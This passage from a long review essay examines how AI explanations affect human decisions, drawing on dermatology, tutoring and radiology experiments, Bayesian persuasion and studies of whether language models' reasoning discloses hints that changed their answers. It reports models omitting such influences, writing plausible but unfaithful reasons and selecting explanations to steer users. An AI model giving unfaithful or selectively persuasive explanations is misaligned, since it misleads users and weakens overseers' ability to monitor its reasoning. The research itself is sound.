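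A shorter explanation can be more persuasive than a longer one. In the watch experiment, people accepted more of the system's proposals when the reasons took less time to read, although with written answers to test questions, people became more confident as the text got longer. Cutting an explanation down to a few words or icons therefore doesn't protect against over-reliance.

### Reasons that expand on request

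An interface can also show a short reason and let people open a longer one. Kulesza and colleagues proposed a similar design in 2013, in which a listener would start with the explanation of a song and open the general account when needed. They found that people mostly consulted the explanations of individual songs and rarely looked at the diagram of the whole system, although half of those who used the diagram went on to describe the process correctly.

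Wang and colleagues tested a version of this on the watch. The icons appeared automatically when the AI was unsure of its recommendation, and otherwise people had to press a button to see them. Of the 44 participants, 28 wanted more control over the length of explanations and liked being able to open or close them, but 30 disliked the extra effort. Icons that were always visible raised trust and satisfaction compared with no explanation, while the version with the button didn't clearly do so.

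Those ratings don't show whether people made better decisions with the button. Lower trust may have been appropriate, given how many of the recommendations were doubtful. The experiment also didn't test a short reason that opens into a longer one, since the hidden version showed no reason until people pressed the button. Fernandes and colleagues left out the drop-down panel that chat services such as ChatGPT often use for the reasoning trace.

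More seriously, people may not open the longer explanation when they most need it. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment never opened a source link. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people spent much less time on an AI's suggestion and explanation when the suggestion matched their first choice. A person who makes the same mistake as the AI will therefore probably not open the longer explanation.

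Opening the details automatically when the AI's confidence is low could help, but only if low confidence predicts errors. Wang and colleagues tested this on 27 recommendations. GPT-4's stated confidence had no clear relationship with human ratings of whether a recommendation was right (a correlation of 0.17). A score that also accounted for how similar GPT-4's answers were when it repeated the task had a stronger correlation, 0.56. Even with that score, the system would often open the details for good recommendations and keep them closed for bad ones.

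The short version should therefore include anything that could by itself change the decision. For example, the one-line request to delete the shop owner's old orders could add that a safer option is available. She would then know she has another choice even if she doesn't open the details to learn about the index.

### When is each length worth using?

When users can't check an answer, the evidence favours very little text. The system can give the answer and, if it has a reliable estimate, the chance that it is right. Further argument takes longer to read and will probably make the user more confident whether or not the answer is correct.

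A short reason is worth adding when it gives the user something to check, such as a voltmeter reading or a sentence in a trusted source. A longer explanation can be worthwhile when it adds more evidence that the user can check. The highlighted paths in the large mazes showed every step, but they still helped because people could check them quickly.

Step-by-step reasoning has the most support for specialists working on difficult cases with an AI that is usually right. A hospital could reasonably choose that format based on the radiology results, even though it isn't clear why it worked. A version that Spitzer and colleagues didn't try, in which the AI reasons step by step but shows the radiologist only its diagnosis, would also be worth testing. If radiologists did just as well with it, the benefit would come from the AI's better answers, and radiologists could skip reading about 190 words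 per patient.

Full descriptions of how a system works suit people who need to correct it, audit it or predict its future behavior. The small music experiment suggests that these descriptions should be complete as well as accurate. Users making a single decision don't need most of that detail, and showing it by default may hide a fact that would have changed their minds.

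## Do experts and lay people respond differently?

Experts tend to follow an AI system's proposals less often than lay people do, so they avoid some of its mistakes but also miss some of its right answers. In a large study of skin diagnosis, written explanations made lay people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, while wrong predictions barely changed physicians' accuracy. The result for physicians is weaker than it looks. In a smaller study, written reasons swayed trained tutors at least as much as lay people.

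### Two experiments on skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 623 lay people judged whether moles in photographs were harmless or melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with help from an AI that was right on ten of them.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of various skin conditions and typed their top three diagnoses for each. Their AI was correct about 79% of the time.

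Both experiments randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of support:

- The AI's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation.
- A heat map of the areas that contributed most to the prediction.
- Three similar photographs with the same diagnosis.
- A written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

The researchers used their own model to make the diagnoses, then gave its predictions to GPT-4V and asked for reasons in short bullet points. GPT-4V's explanations therefore supported the wrong diagnoses as well as the right ones.

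The figures here come from the study's preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI). *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports on the published version and gives the same main figures for written explanations.

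### Lay people followed the AI in both directions

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw its prediction.

| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
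| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Because this is a yes/no task, lower accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong means that more people followed the AI. Written explanations therefore raised acceptance of right predictions by 4.8 points more than the bare prediction did, and acceptance of wrong ones by 6.5 points more. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but their sum is (11.3 points, p = .032).

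Discernment fell by 1.7 points more with written explanations than without, a much smaller effect. Xu and colleagues don't test this difference, and it could easily be due to chance.

The written explanations had an effect even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, poor written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by roughly 10 points more than poor heat maps or poorly chosen similar photographs did. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between how confident people were and how often they were right.

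With AI support, people became about 11 points better at recognising harmless moles, but their ability to spot melanomas barely changed. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. That is useful, but the overall accuracy figure counts a false alarm the same as a missed cancer.

### How accurate does the AI need to be?

Written explanations came out ahead overall because the AI was usually right. Xu and colleagues don't work out what would happen with a less accurate AI, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If p is the AI's accuracy and the effects in the table stay fixed, lay people's accuracy changes by:

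written explanation: 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

prediction only: 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

When ten of 12 predictions are correct, these figures give a gain of about 7.7 points for written explanations and 4.7 for the bare prediction, close to the measured results. The gains are equal when the share of correct predictions, p, is 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. Below that, written explanations do worse than the bare prediction.

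By that point, however, both kinds of support already make people less accurate. The prediction alone does so once the AI is right less than about 63% of the time, and the written explanation does so below about 61%. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's article that a wrong model hurts people more than a right one helps them, and that the overall gain depended on having a very good model.

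An accuracy below 58% is plausible. The model the researchers trained for the physicians' task had a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the categories of skin condition) of about 48%. They then selected photographs so that participants would see it succeed about 79% of the time.

The 58% threshold is very uncertain. It would be 80% if written explanations raised acceptance of correct predictions by 2 points and of wrong ones by 8, and 20% if those effects were reversed. Both possibilities fit the study's confidence intervals. People might also follow a less accurate AI less readily if they noticed its mistakes.

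The threshold also weights all errors equally. At 83% accuracy, written explanations produced about 3.7 additional correct answers for each additional mistake, so a prediction without an explanation would still be better if one such mistake did more harm than 3.7 additional correct answers prevented.

### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, heat maps by 21.6, similar photographs by 21.0 and written explanations by 17.7. Written explanations therefore added nothing to the benefit of the prediction, although the 8-point gap between written explanations and the prediction alone could be due to chance.

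When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about two points, whichever kind of support they had. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians relied on their own expertise instead of following the AI's errors.

But the physicians' accuracy was already very low, so it could not fall much. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician thinks it is eczema, and the AI wrongly suggests psoriasis. A physician who switches to psoriasis has followed a wrong proposal but scores zero both before and after. Lay people started at about 70% accuracy, so their scores could fall much further.

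The experiment was also small for this purpose. Its 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of support and order, so each combination had about 19 people, who each saw two or three wrong predictions. When the AI was wrong, the estimated effect of written explanations compared with the bare prediction ranges from 9 points worse to 15 points better.

If the physicians did resist the AI's errors, they also resisted many of its right answers. The AI was right about four times in five, but the physicians using it listed the correct diagnosis first only about a third of the time. They included it in their top three about 60% of the time, so many of them probably ranked the AI's suggestion below their own favourite. That may be sensible caution before further tests, but it would be harmful if the physician acted only on the first diagnosis.

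Written explanations may have helped physicians judge how sure to be. Among those who saw them, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. Physicians could still have been poorly calibrated, since someone can be more confident on the cases they get right and still be overconfident on all of them. The result also comes from only a fraction of the 153 physicians.

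### Testing a reason or learning from it

Xu suggests in Zewe's article that experts and lay people use explanations differently. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasons against their training, while a lay person may have no firm opinion and so relies on the explanation to form one.

For example, the AI labelled a harmless but unusual-looking mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole did look uneven, and participants had just learned from the researchers' tutorial that asymmetry is a warning sign. They could check the reason against the photograph and still reach the wrong answer. A dermatologist would know that some harmless moles are also asymmetrical.

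GPT-4V rarely described features that weren't in the photograph. More often, it cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Such reasons are roughly true, so it takes training to notice that they are weak.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found a similar difference in how they worked. Experts more often broke tasks into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied the output or checked it only superficially.

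The skin experiments don't test this mechanism directly, because nobody recorded how participants used the explanations. The physicians' first diagnoses were also wrong nearly nine times in ten, so many physicians were checking the AI against a wrong diagnosis. Physicians who simply distrusted AI would have produced similar results.

### The medical students

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so their results could differ because of the tasks rather than their expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. After adjusting for other characteristics, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (p = .037).

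This is a fairer comparison, but the label "deferential" is misleading. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting two difficult cases wrong and being labeled deferential. People who know less dermatology will get the label more often even if they never follow the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's prediction.

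In the study's model, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were about 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but people with less than one year or more than 20 hardly differed from the one-to-three-year group. The model therefore shows no steady trend, although Columbia DBMI describes the physicians' resilience as increasing directly with clinical experience.

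### Trained tutors who rejected good advice

A study of tutoring shows more clearly what experts lose by resisting the AI, because experts and lay people did the same yes/no task. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Good praise recognises the student's effort on something specific, so "good job" is too vague.

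Each participant judged 20 responses without AI and 20 with each of four displays: GPT-4's verdict alone, the verdict with written reasons, the verdict with highlighted words, or all three. The AI was right 80% of the time. The table shows acceptance rates for two of the displays, calculated from participants' error rates.

| Display | Group | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discernment | Accuracy |
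|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Tutors | 79.4% | 66.0% | 13.4 points | 70.3% |
| Verdict only | Lay people | 86.6% | 75.5% | 11.1 points | 74.2% |
| With written reasons | Tutors | 84.4% | 75.0% | 9.4 points | 72.6% |
| With written reasons | Lay people | 88.5% | 79.7% | 8.8 points | 74.8% |

When they saw only the AI's verdict, the tutors were slightly better than the lay people at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but they were less accurate overall because they rejected more of its right answers. If the AI were right half the time and each group still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the tutors would be about one point more accurate.

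Written reasons made people accept more of both right and wrong verdicts, without a significant change in accuracy. They raised the tutors' acceptance of wrong verdicts by 9 points and the lay people's by about 4. Chen and colleagues don't report whether this difference is statistically significant, but it conflicts with the idea that expertise protects people from persuasive text. With written reasons alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how often they followed wrong verdicts or rejected right ones.

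Perhaps the tutors weren't experts at this task. Without AI, they were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the lay people. Everyone had just completed a short lesson on effective praise, and the tutors' average age was only 22. They may have felt more qualified to overrule the AI without being better at spotting its mistakes.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) treats how expert people think they are as a variable separate from their credentials. It describes earlier research in which experts discounted advice even when it was better than their own judgement, while novices followed poor advice without enough scrutiny.

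*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI investment advice, also found a gap between trust and reliance. People with less investment expertise moved further towards the AI's view than those with more expertise, who rated the AI higher on moral trust.

### When the AI answers first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Some made their own diagnosis first, then saw the prediction and could revise. Others saw the prediction from the start and reconsidered their answer after it disappeared.

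Among physicians given written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the AI went first. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance, but the difference shrank to about 12 points after adjustment for other characteristics and could be due to chance (p = .15). Lay people showed a smaller increase, about 8 points on average, which was also not significant after adjustment. The order made little difference to final accuracy in either group.

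These results are compatible with a real effect of order and give some support to having people decide before they see the AI's view. But they are too weak to show that answering first keeps physicians safe.

### Experts can still be misled

A radiology experiment provides stronger evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These radiologists were usually right on their own, unlike the physicians judging skin conditions, so the experiment could detect a drop in accuracy.

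*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians were more likely to agree with diagnoses when a language model explained them, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

Specialists may gain more from explanations than primary care physicians do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. Spitzer and colleagues also found that radiologists were more accurate with step-by-step explanations, though much of the benefit may have come from the AI giving better answers in that format.

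## When does an explanation inform, and when does it only persuade?

An explanation gives a user evidence for a proposal only if the system would be less likely to produce an equally convincing one for a wrong proposal. In the skin-diagnosis experiments, GPT-4V wrote reasons for whichever diagnosis it received, so people could not infer that a diagnosis was right just because GPT-4V had found reasons for it. The reasons could still have helped if those for wrong diagnoses were noticeably weaker.

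### How far should an explanation change a user's mind?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(explanation | proposal right) / P(explanation | proposal wrong)

Odds compare the chance that the proposal is right with the chance that it is wrong, so a 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3. The prior odds are the user's odds before reading the explanation, and the posterior odds are what they should be afterwards. P(explanation | proposal right) is the chance that the system would produce an explanation this convincing if its proposal were right. Dividing that by the chance that it would produce one this convincing if its proposal were wrong gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the explanation is as evidence.

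Suppose a user thinks a proposal has a 70% chance of being right, and the system produces convincing explanations for 90% of its right proposals and 60% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it should raise the user's odds from 7:3 to 7:2, or about 78%. If the system is convincing 90% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1, so a convincing explanation is no evidence that the proposal is right and the user should stay at 70%.

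Users rarely know how often a system is convincing when it is wrong, so they have to guess. Someone who starts out 70% sure that a proposal is right and guesses 30% will triple the odds and end up 87.5% sure. If the true figure is 90%, that extra confidence has no basis, and it can be expensive. Say that accepting a wrong proposal costs $100 and checking it costs $20. At 70%, the expected loss from not checking is $30, so the check is worth making. At 87.5%, the expected loss seems to be only $12.50, so the user skips the check.

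People may make this mistake because they are used to explanations from other people. Someone who doesn't understand tax law usually struggles to write three fluent paragraphs defending a wrong answer about it, but a language model does this easily.

The formula also implies that a weak explanation should lower a user's confidence. In the first example, the system's explanations are unconvincing for 10% of right proposals and 40% of wrong ones, so an unconvincing explanation should lower the user's confidence from 70% to about 37%. Averaged over all the explanations the system might write, the user's confidence should stay at 70%. A user who becomes more confident after almost every explanation is therefore making a mistake.

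### Do wrong answers come with weaker explanations?

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, examined whether the text of explanations differs between right and wrong answers. The language model DeepSeek-R1 sorted about 100,000 film reviews, news items and short descriptions into categories and explained each choice. A much simpler program identified the words that counted for or against a category. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned substantially more words that counted against its chosen category when the choice was wrong than when it was right.

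This suggests that explanations carry some evidence, but readers might not be able to use it. Patil scored the words against the category that the simpler program chose. If DeepSeek-R1 called a scathing review positive and the program called it negative, any warm phrase that DeepSeek-R1 quoted would count as contradicting evidence. The pattern may therefore mostly show that the two disagreed. A reader who didn't have the program's answer would see an explanation full of warm phrases and no sign of the disagreement.

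In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people could tell the difference. They showed high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The table covers four of the groups. The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

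| Shown with the problem | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 1.14 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 1.24 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 1.38 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a person's acceptance, which measures how strongly an onlooker should treat that acceptance as evidence that the answer is right.

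Palod and colleagues' figures don't support the second half of their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". Acceptance of right answers rose by 14 or 15 points with the arguments and full traces, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 2 to 5. They also report an increase in "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but that share was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation. With only 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, so the study is only weak evidence that explanations inform.

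### True reasons, chosen for effect

The likelihood ratio also depends on how the system chose its reasons. Suppose a travel assistant recommends a hotel and quotes three favourable guest reviews, all genuine. At a good hotel 90% of reviews are favourable, and at a bad one 50%. If the assistant picked the three at random, the chance of all three being favourable is 73% at a good hotel and 12.5% at a bad one, a ratio of about 5.8. A user who was 70% confident that the hotel was good should now be about 93% confident.

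If the assistant searched for three favourable reviews, it would have found them at either hotel, so the user's estimate should stay at 70%. The quotations are identical in both cases, so the user can't tell from them how the assistant found them.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even a careful reader who knows about the selection can be swayed by it. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, while the judge wants just verdicts and convicts only if the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which investigation to run, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

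The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the guilty 30% if an investigation settles every case. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, though she knows that only 30 are guilty.

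| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Just verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Settles every case | 30 | 100 |
| Chosen by the prosecutor | 60 | 70 |

In the formula, the investigation has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, just enough to turn prior odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. The judge's average belief is still 30% (60% of cases at 50%, and the rest at zero), but the prosecutor can choose how that average is split across cases. Clearing 40 people loses the prosecutor no convictions, because the judge would have acquitted them anyway, and it makes the remaining 60 just likely enough to be guilty that the judge convicts them.

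Nobody deceives the judge. She knows how the investigation works and that the prosecutor designed it to get convictions, and following its findings is still the best she can do. Yet she gets no more verdicts right than if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

A developer who decides what kind of reasons a system will show is in a position similar to the prosecutor's. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats the rule for choosing which features of a case to highlight as a signal of this kind, and allows for readers who differ in how well they interpret it.

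Some designers build systems that select explanations to steer users' decisions. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024) describes X-Selector, which predicts what a user would decide after seeing each possible combination of explanations. It then shows the combination that should bring the decision closest to the AI's suggestion. This helps when the suggestion is good, but the method would steer users just as strongly toward a bad suggestion.

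Partial information can also do harm when nobody is trying to influence the user. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) studies people who change their behaviour in response to an explanation. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that more savings would raise her score. She might then borrow the money from a relative, not knowing that the new debt would lower her score by more than the savings would raise it. The paper argues that counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have altered the decision, don't mislead people in this way.

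The courtroom model simplifies a lot. It requires a list of all possible states of the world, which Tadepalli expects nobody could write in most real cases (*Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's post about persuasive AI).

Its other assumptions favour the reader. The prosecutor can't hide the investigation's result, whereas a language model that writes its reasons after choosing an answer can leave out anything unfavourable. The judge also knows exactly how often the investigation implicates innocent people. If she mistakenly believed it implicated only one in ten of them, she would think an implicated defendant was 81% likely to be guilty.

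### Plausible and faithful explanations

A faithful explanation gives the system's real grounds, which would let users judge for themselves how much weight those grounds deserve. A plausible explanation is one that readers find convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that researchers shouldn't confuse the two, because an explanation can be either without being the other. For example, developers can train a program to imitate people's written explanations, which makes its text plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful.

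A faithful explanation doesn't make an answer right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer and accurately describe the bad reasoning behind it. This gives the reader a chance to see what went wrong. A wrong answer is more dangerous when its explanation is plausible but unrelated to how the model reached it.

Developers have an incentive to make explanations plausible, since users rate convincing explanations highly. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue. Users can't easily correct for it. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and others in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

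### Do models mention what influenced them?

The usual test is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the main results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert changed models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two models that reason at length before answering. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

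Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged when the answer switched |
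|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new scoring counted more things as an acknowledgement. Different scoring methods can give very different rates for the same model, such as 68.3% and 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. A model that switched to the hinted answer for an unrelated reason would also count as unfaithful.

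More worryingly for users, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers.

Young takes this as a sign that models suppress information they have. The models may instead be writing short answers that leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer won't learn about the hint.

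Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because better models are less easily swayed by hints, and a model that ignores the hint has no influence to disclose. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful one should.

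For example, a model says that one patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer then has to predict its answer for a patient who is the same except for age. If age was decisive, a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% would score one-third.

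Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than another model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. However, the observers were also language models, and people may learn less from the same explanations.

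Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

In the income task, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changing their sex, race or age didn't. The models seem to have been struggling to describe how they used the most relevant facts, rather than hiding their social biases.

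*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested the reasons models give for rejecting alternatives, which users see whenever an agent lists the options it rejected. One question asked which film's director died later. Llama-3.1-8B rejected a film on the grounds that its profile didn't mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence stating a date of death, but not when the added sentence was about a Chilean football league.

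In one of three designs, supplying the missing fact changed the choice clearly more often than an irrelevant sentence did, but in the other two the difference was not significant. The strongest effect came from where Rastogi added the irrelevant sentence, which affected the choice more when it was added to the rejected option than to one the model hadn't mentioned. In about 32% of specific rejections, the profile already contained the "missing" fact. These models were small and already old in 2026, but a user can easily check whether a fact is really missing by reading the profile.

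It is unclear whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits to a text would change their own answer, and then made those edits. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point improvement in faithfulness. Young found almost no relationship with size, and Mayne and colleagues found one only in some families of open models. All three results could be correct, because the studies define faithfulness very differently.

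### Does the user need the real reason?

As Fok and Weld argued, an explanation that lets the user confirm the answer needn't be faithful. If a system reports that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, the user can multiply the two numbers and be certain. In the formula, the chance of seeing this explanation with a wrong answer is zero, because no two smaller whole numbers multiply to give a prime.

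Other claims are about the system itself. Suppose an assistant recommends an investment fund because the fund pays a commission to the company that runs the assistant, but it tells the user only that the fund's fees are low. The user confirms this, but hundreds of other funds may have low fees too, so this doesn't show that the fund is the best choice. A faithful explanation would mention the commission.

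The same applies when the user can't follow the argument. If a model takes its answer from a supposed Stanford professor and then writes a page of physics to support it, a reader who doesn't know physics should trust the answer only as much as they trust the professor. A convincing explanation makes it look as if two sources agree.

Users also need faithful explanations when they approve more than one action at a time. Someone who read GPT-5.2's explanation of the driving dilemma might have let it handle similar cases, expecting it never to swerve. Being able to check the justification for the first decision wouldn't have protected them, because they were relying on the stated principle to hold in later cases.

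One objection is that explanations may not need to be perfectly faithful. Young describes an argument by Baker and others that a reasoning trace can be useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't match the computation exactly, as long as it tends to contain signs of bad behaviour when the model behaves badly. This is reasonable for an auditor who reads thousands of traces, but it helps much less with a single decision, because the user can't tell whether that trace is one of the exceptions.

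Faithfulness therefore matters more when users are less able to check the content, but users who can't check the content usually can't check faithfulness either.

### Can an explanation manipulate without intent?

Uninformative explanations can change people's decisions even when nobody meant to mislead them. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sets out several accounts.

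One account holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. This doesn't describe explanations well, because they work by giving readers something to reason about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a broader version that includes weakening someone's capacity to reason, but requires the manipulator to do so deliberately. That would exclude a system that writes persuasive text only as a side effect of its training.

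Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend another account, in which manipulation is hidden influence. This fits better, because the reader can see the three hotel reviews but not the search that produced them. However, it implies that the prosecutor doesn't manipulate the judge, since the judge knows everything about the investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though the victim is almost certain to notice them.

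Manipulation might instead mean exploiting a weakness. Readers' tendency to mistake fluency for accuracy seems to be one such weakness, and a system could exploit it without anyone intending it to. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, doubts that exploiting a weakness is enough for manipulation. A manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits a weakness, but we wouldn't call that manipulation.

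Klenk was responding to Wang's argument about FICO scores, which most American lenders use to decide who gets credit. Wang thinks publishing what goes into the score can itself manipulate people. They learn that it rewards paying on time, come to see its standards as natural, and stop asking whether the system is fair, which suits the lenders. Klenk objects that taking norms for granted is an ordinary human tendency rather than a vulnerability. An unfair system would also be no better if its owners kept it secret.

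Klenk still thinks transparency can be manipulative, for a different reason. On the "indifference view", people manipulate when they choose a way of influencing someone because it works, rather than to show that person the reasons that bear on the decision. Suppose a company explains its algorithm by video. This is manipulative if the company chose video because it makes them look friendly, even if every word is true, but not if it chose video because people learn more from it.

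This account fits AI explanations best because it doesn't require anyone to wish the user harm. It doesn't require a conscious intention either. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* notes that a website's design can serve a function that no individual intended. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on users' approval, the model's explanations take the form they do because users approve of it, whether or not it helps anyone judge the answer.

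Researchers in AI have reached similar views. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposes a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent but excludes chance errors by requiring that the system's objective reward the behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says a notion of intent has some use in identifying systems that reliably act on such incentives. It adds that researchers don't agree on how to detect intent, especially in language models, whose internal model of the world is hard to inspect.

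Selecting reasons can be manipulative even though every explanation leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "nudges", small changes in how people see their options, which are sometimes defended on the grounds that such influence is unavoidable. Its example is a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

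On the indifference view, a company that chooses explanations only because they increase sales manipulates its customers even when the explanations happen to give them excellent reasons, while a company that honestly tries to inform people and fails doesn't manipulate them. Klenk accepts this odd consequence. But it means the view can't replace the likelihood ratio, which measures whether an explanation gives evidence, regardless of why anyone chose it.

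A developer's choices between explanations may be an outsider's best clue to whether they are meant to inform or persuade. A new style of explanation might make users better at rejecting wrong proposals but also make them accept fewer proposals overall. A developer who drops it because acceptance fell is choosing explanations for how well they persuade, even if every sentence in them is true.

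## How far do explanations change what people believe?

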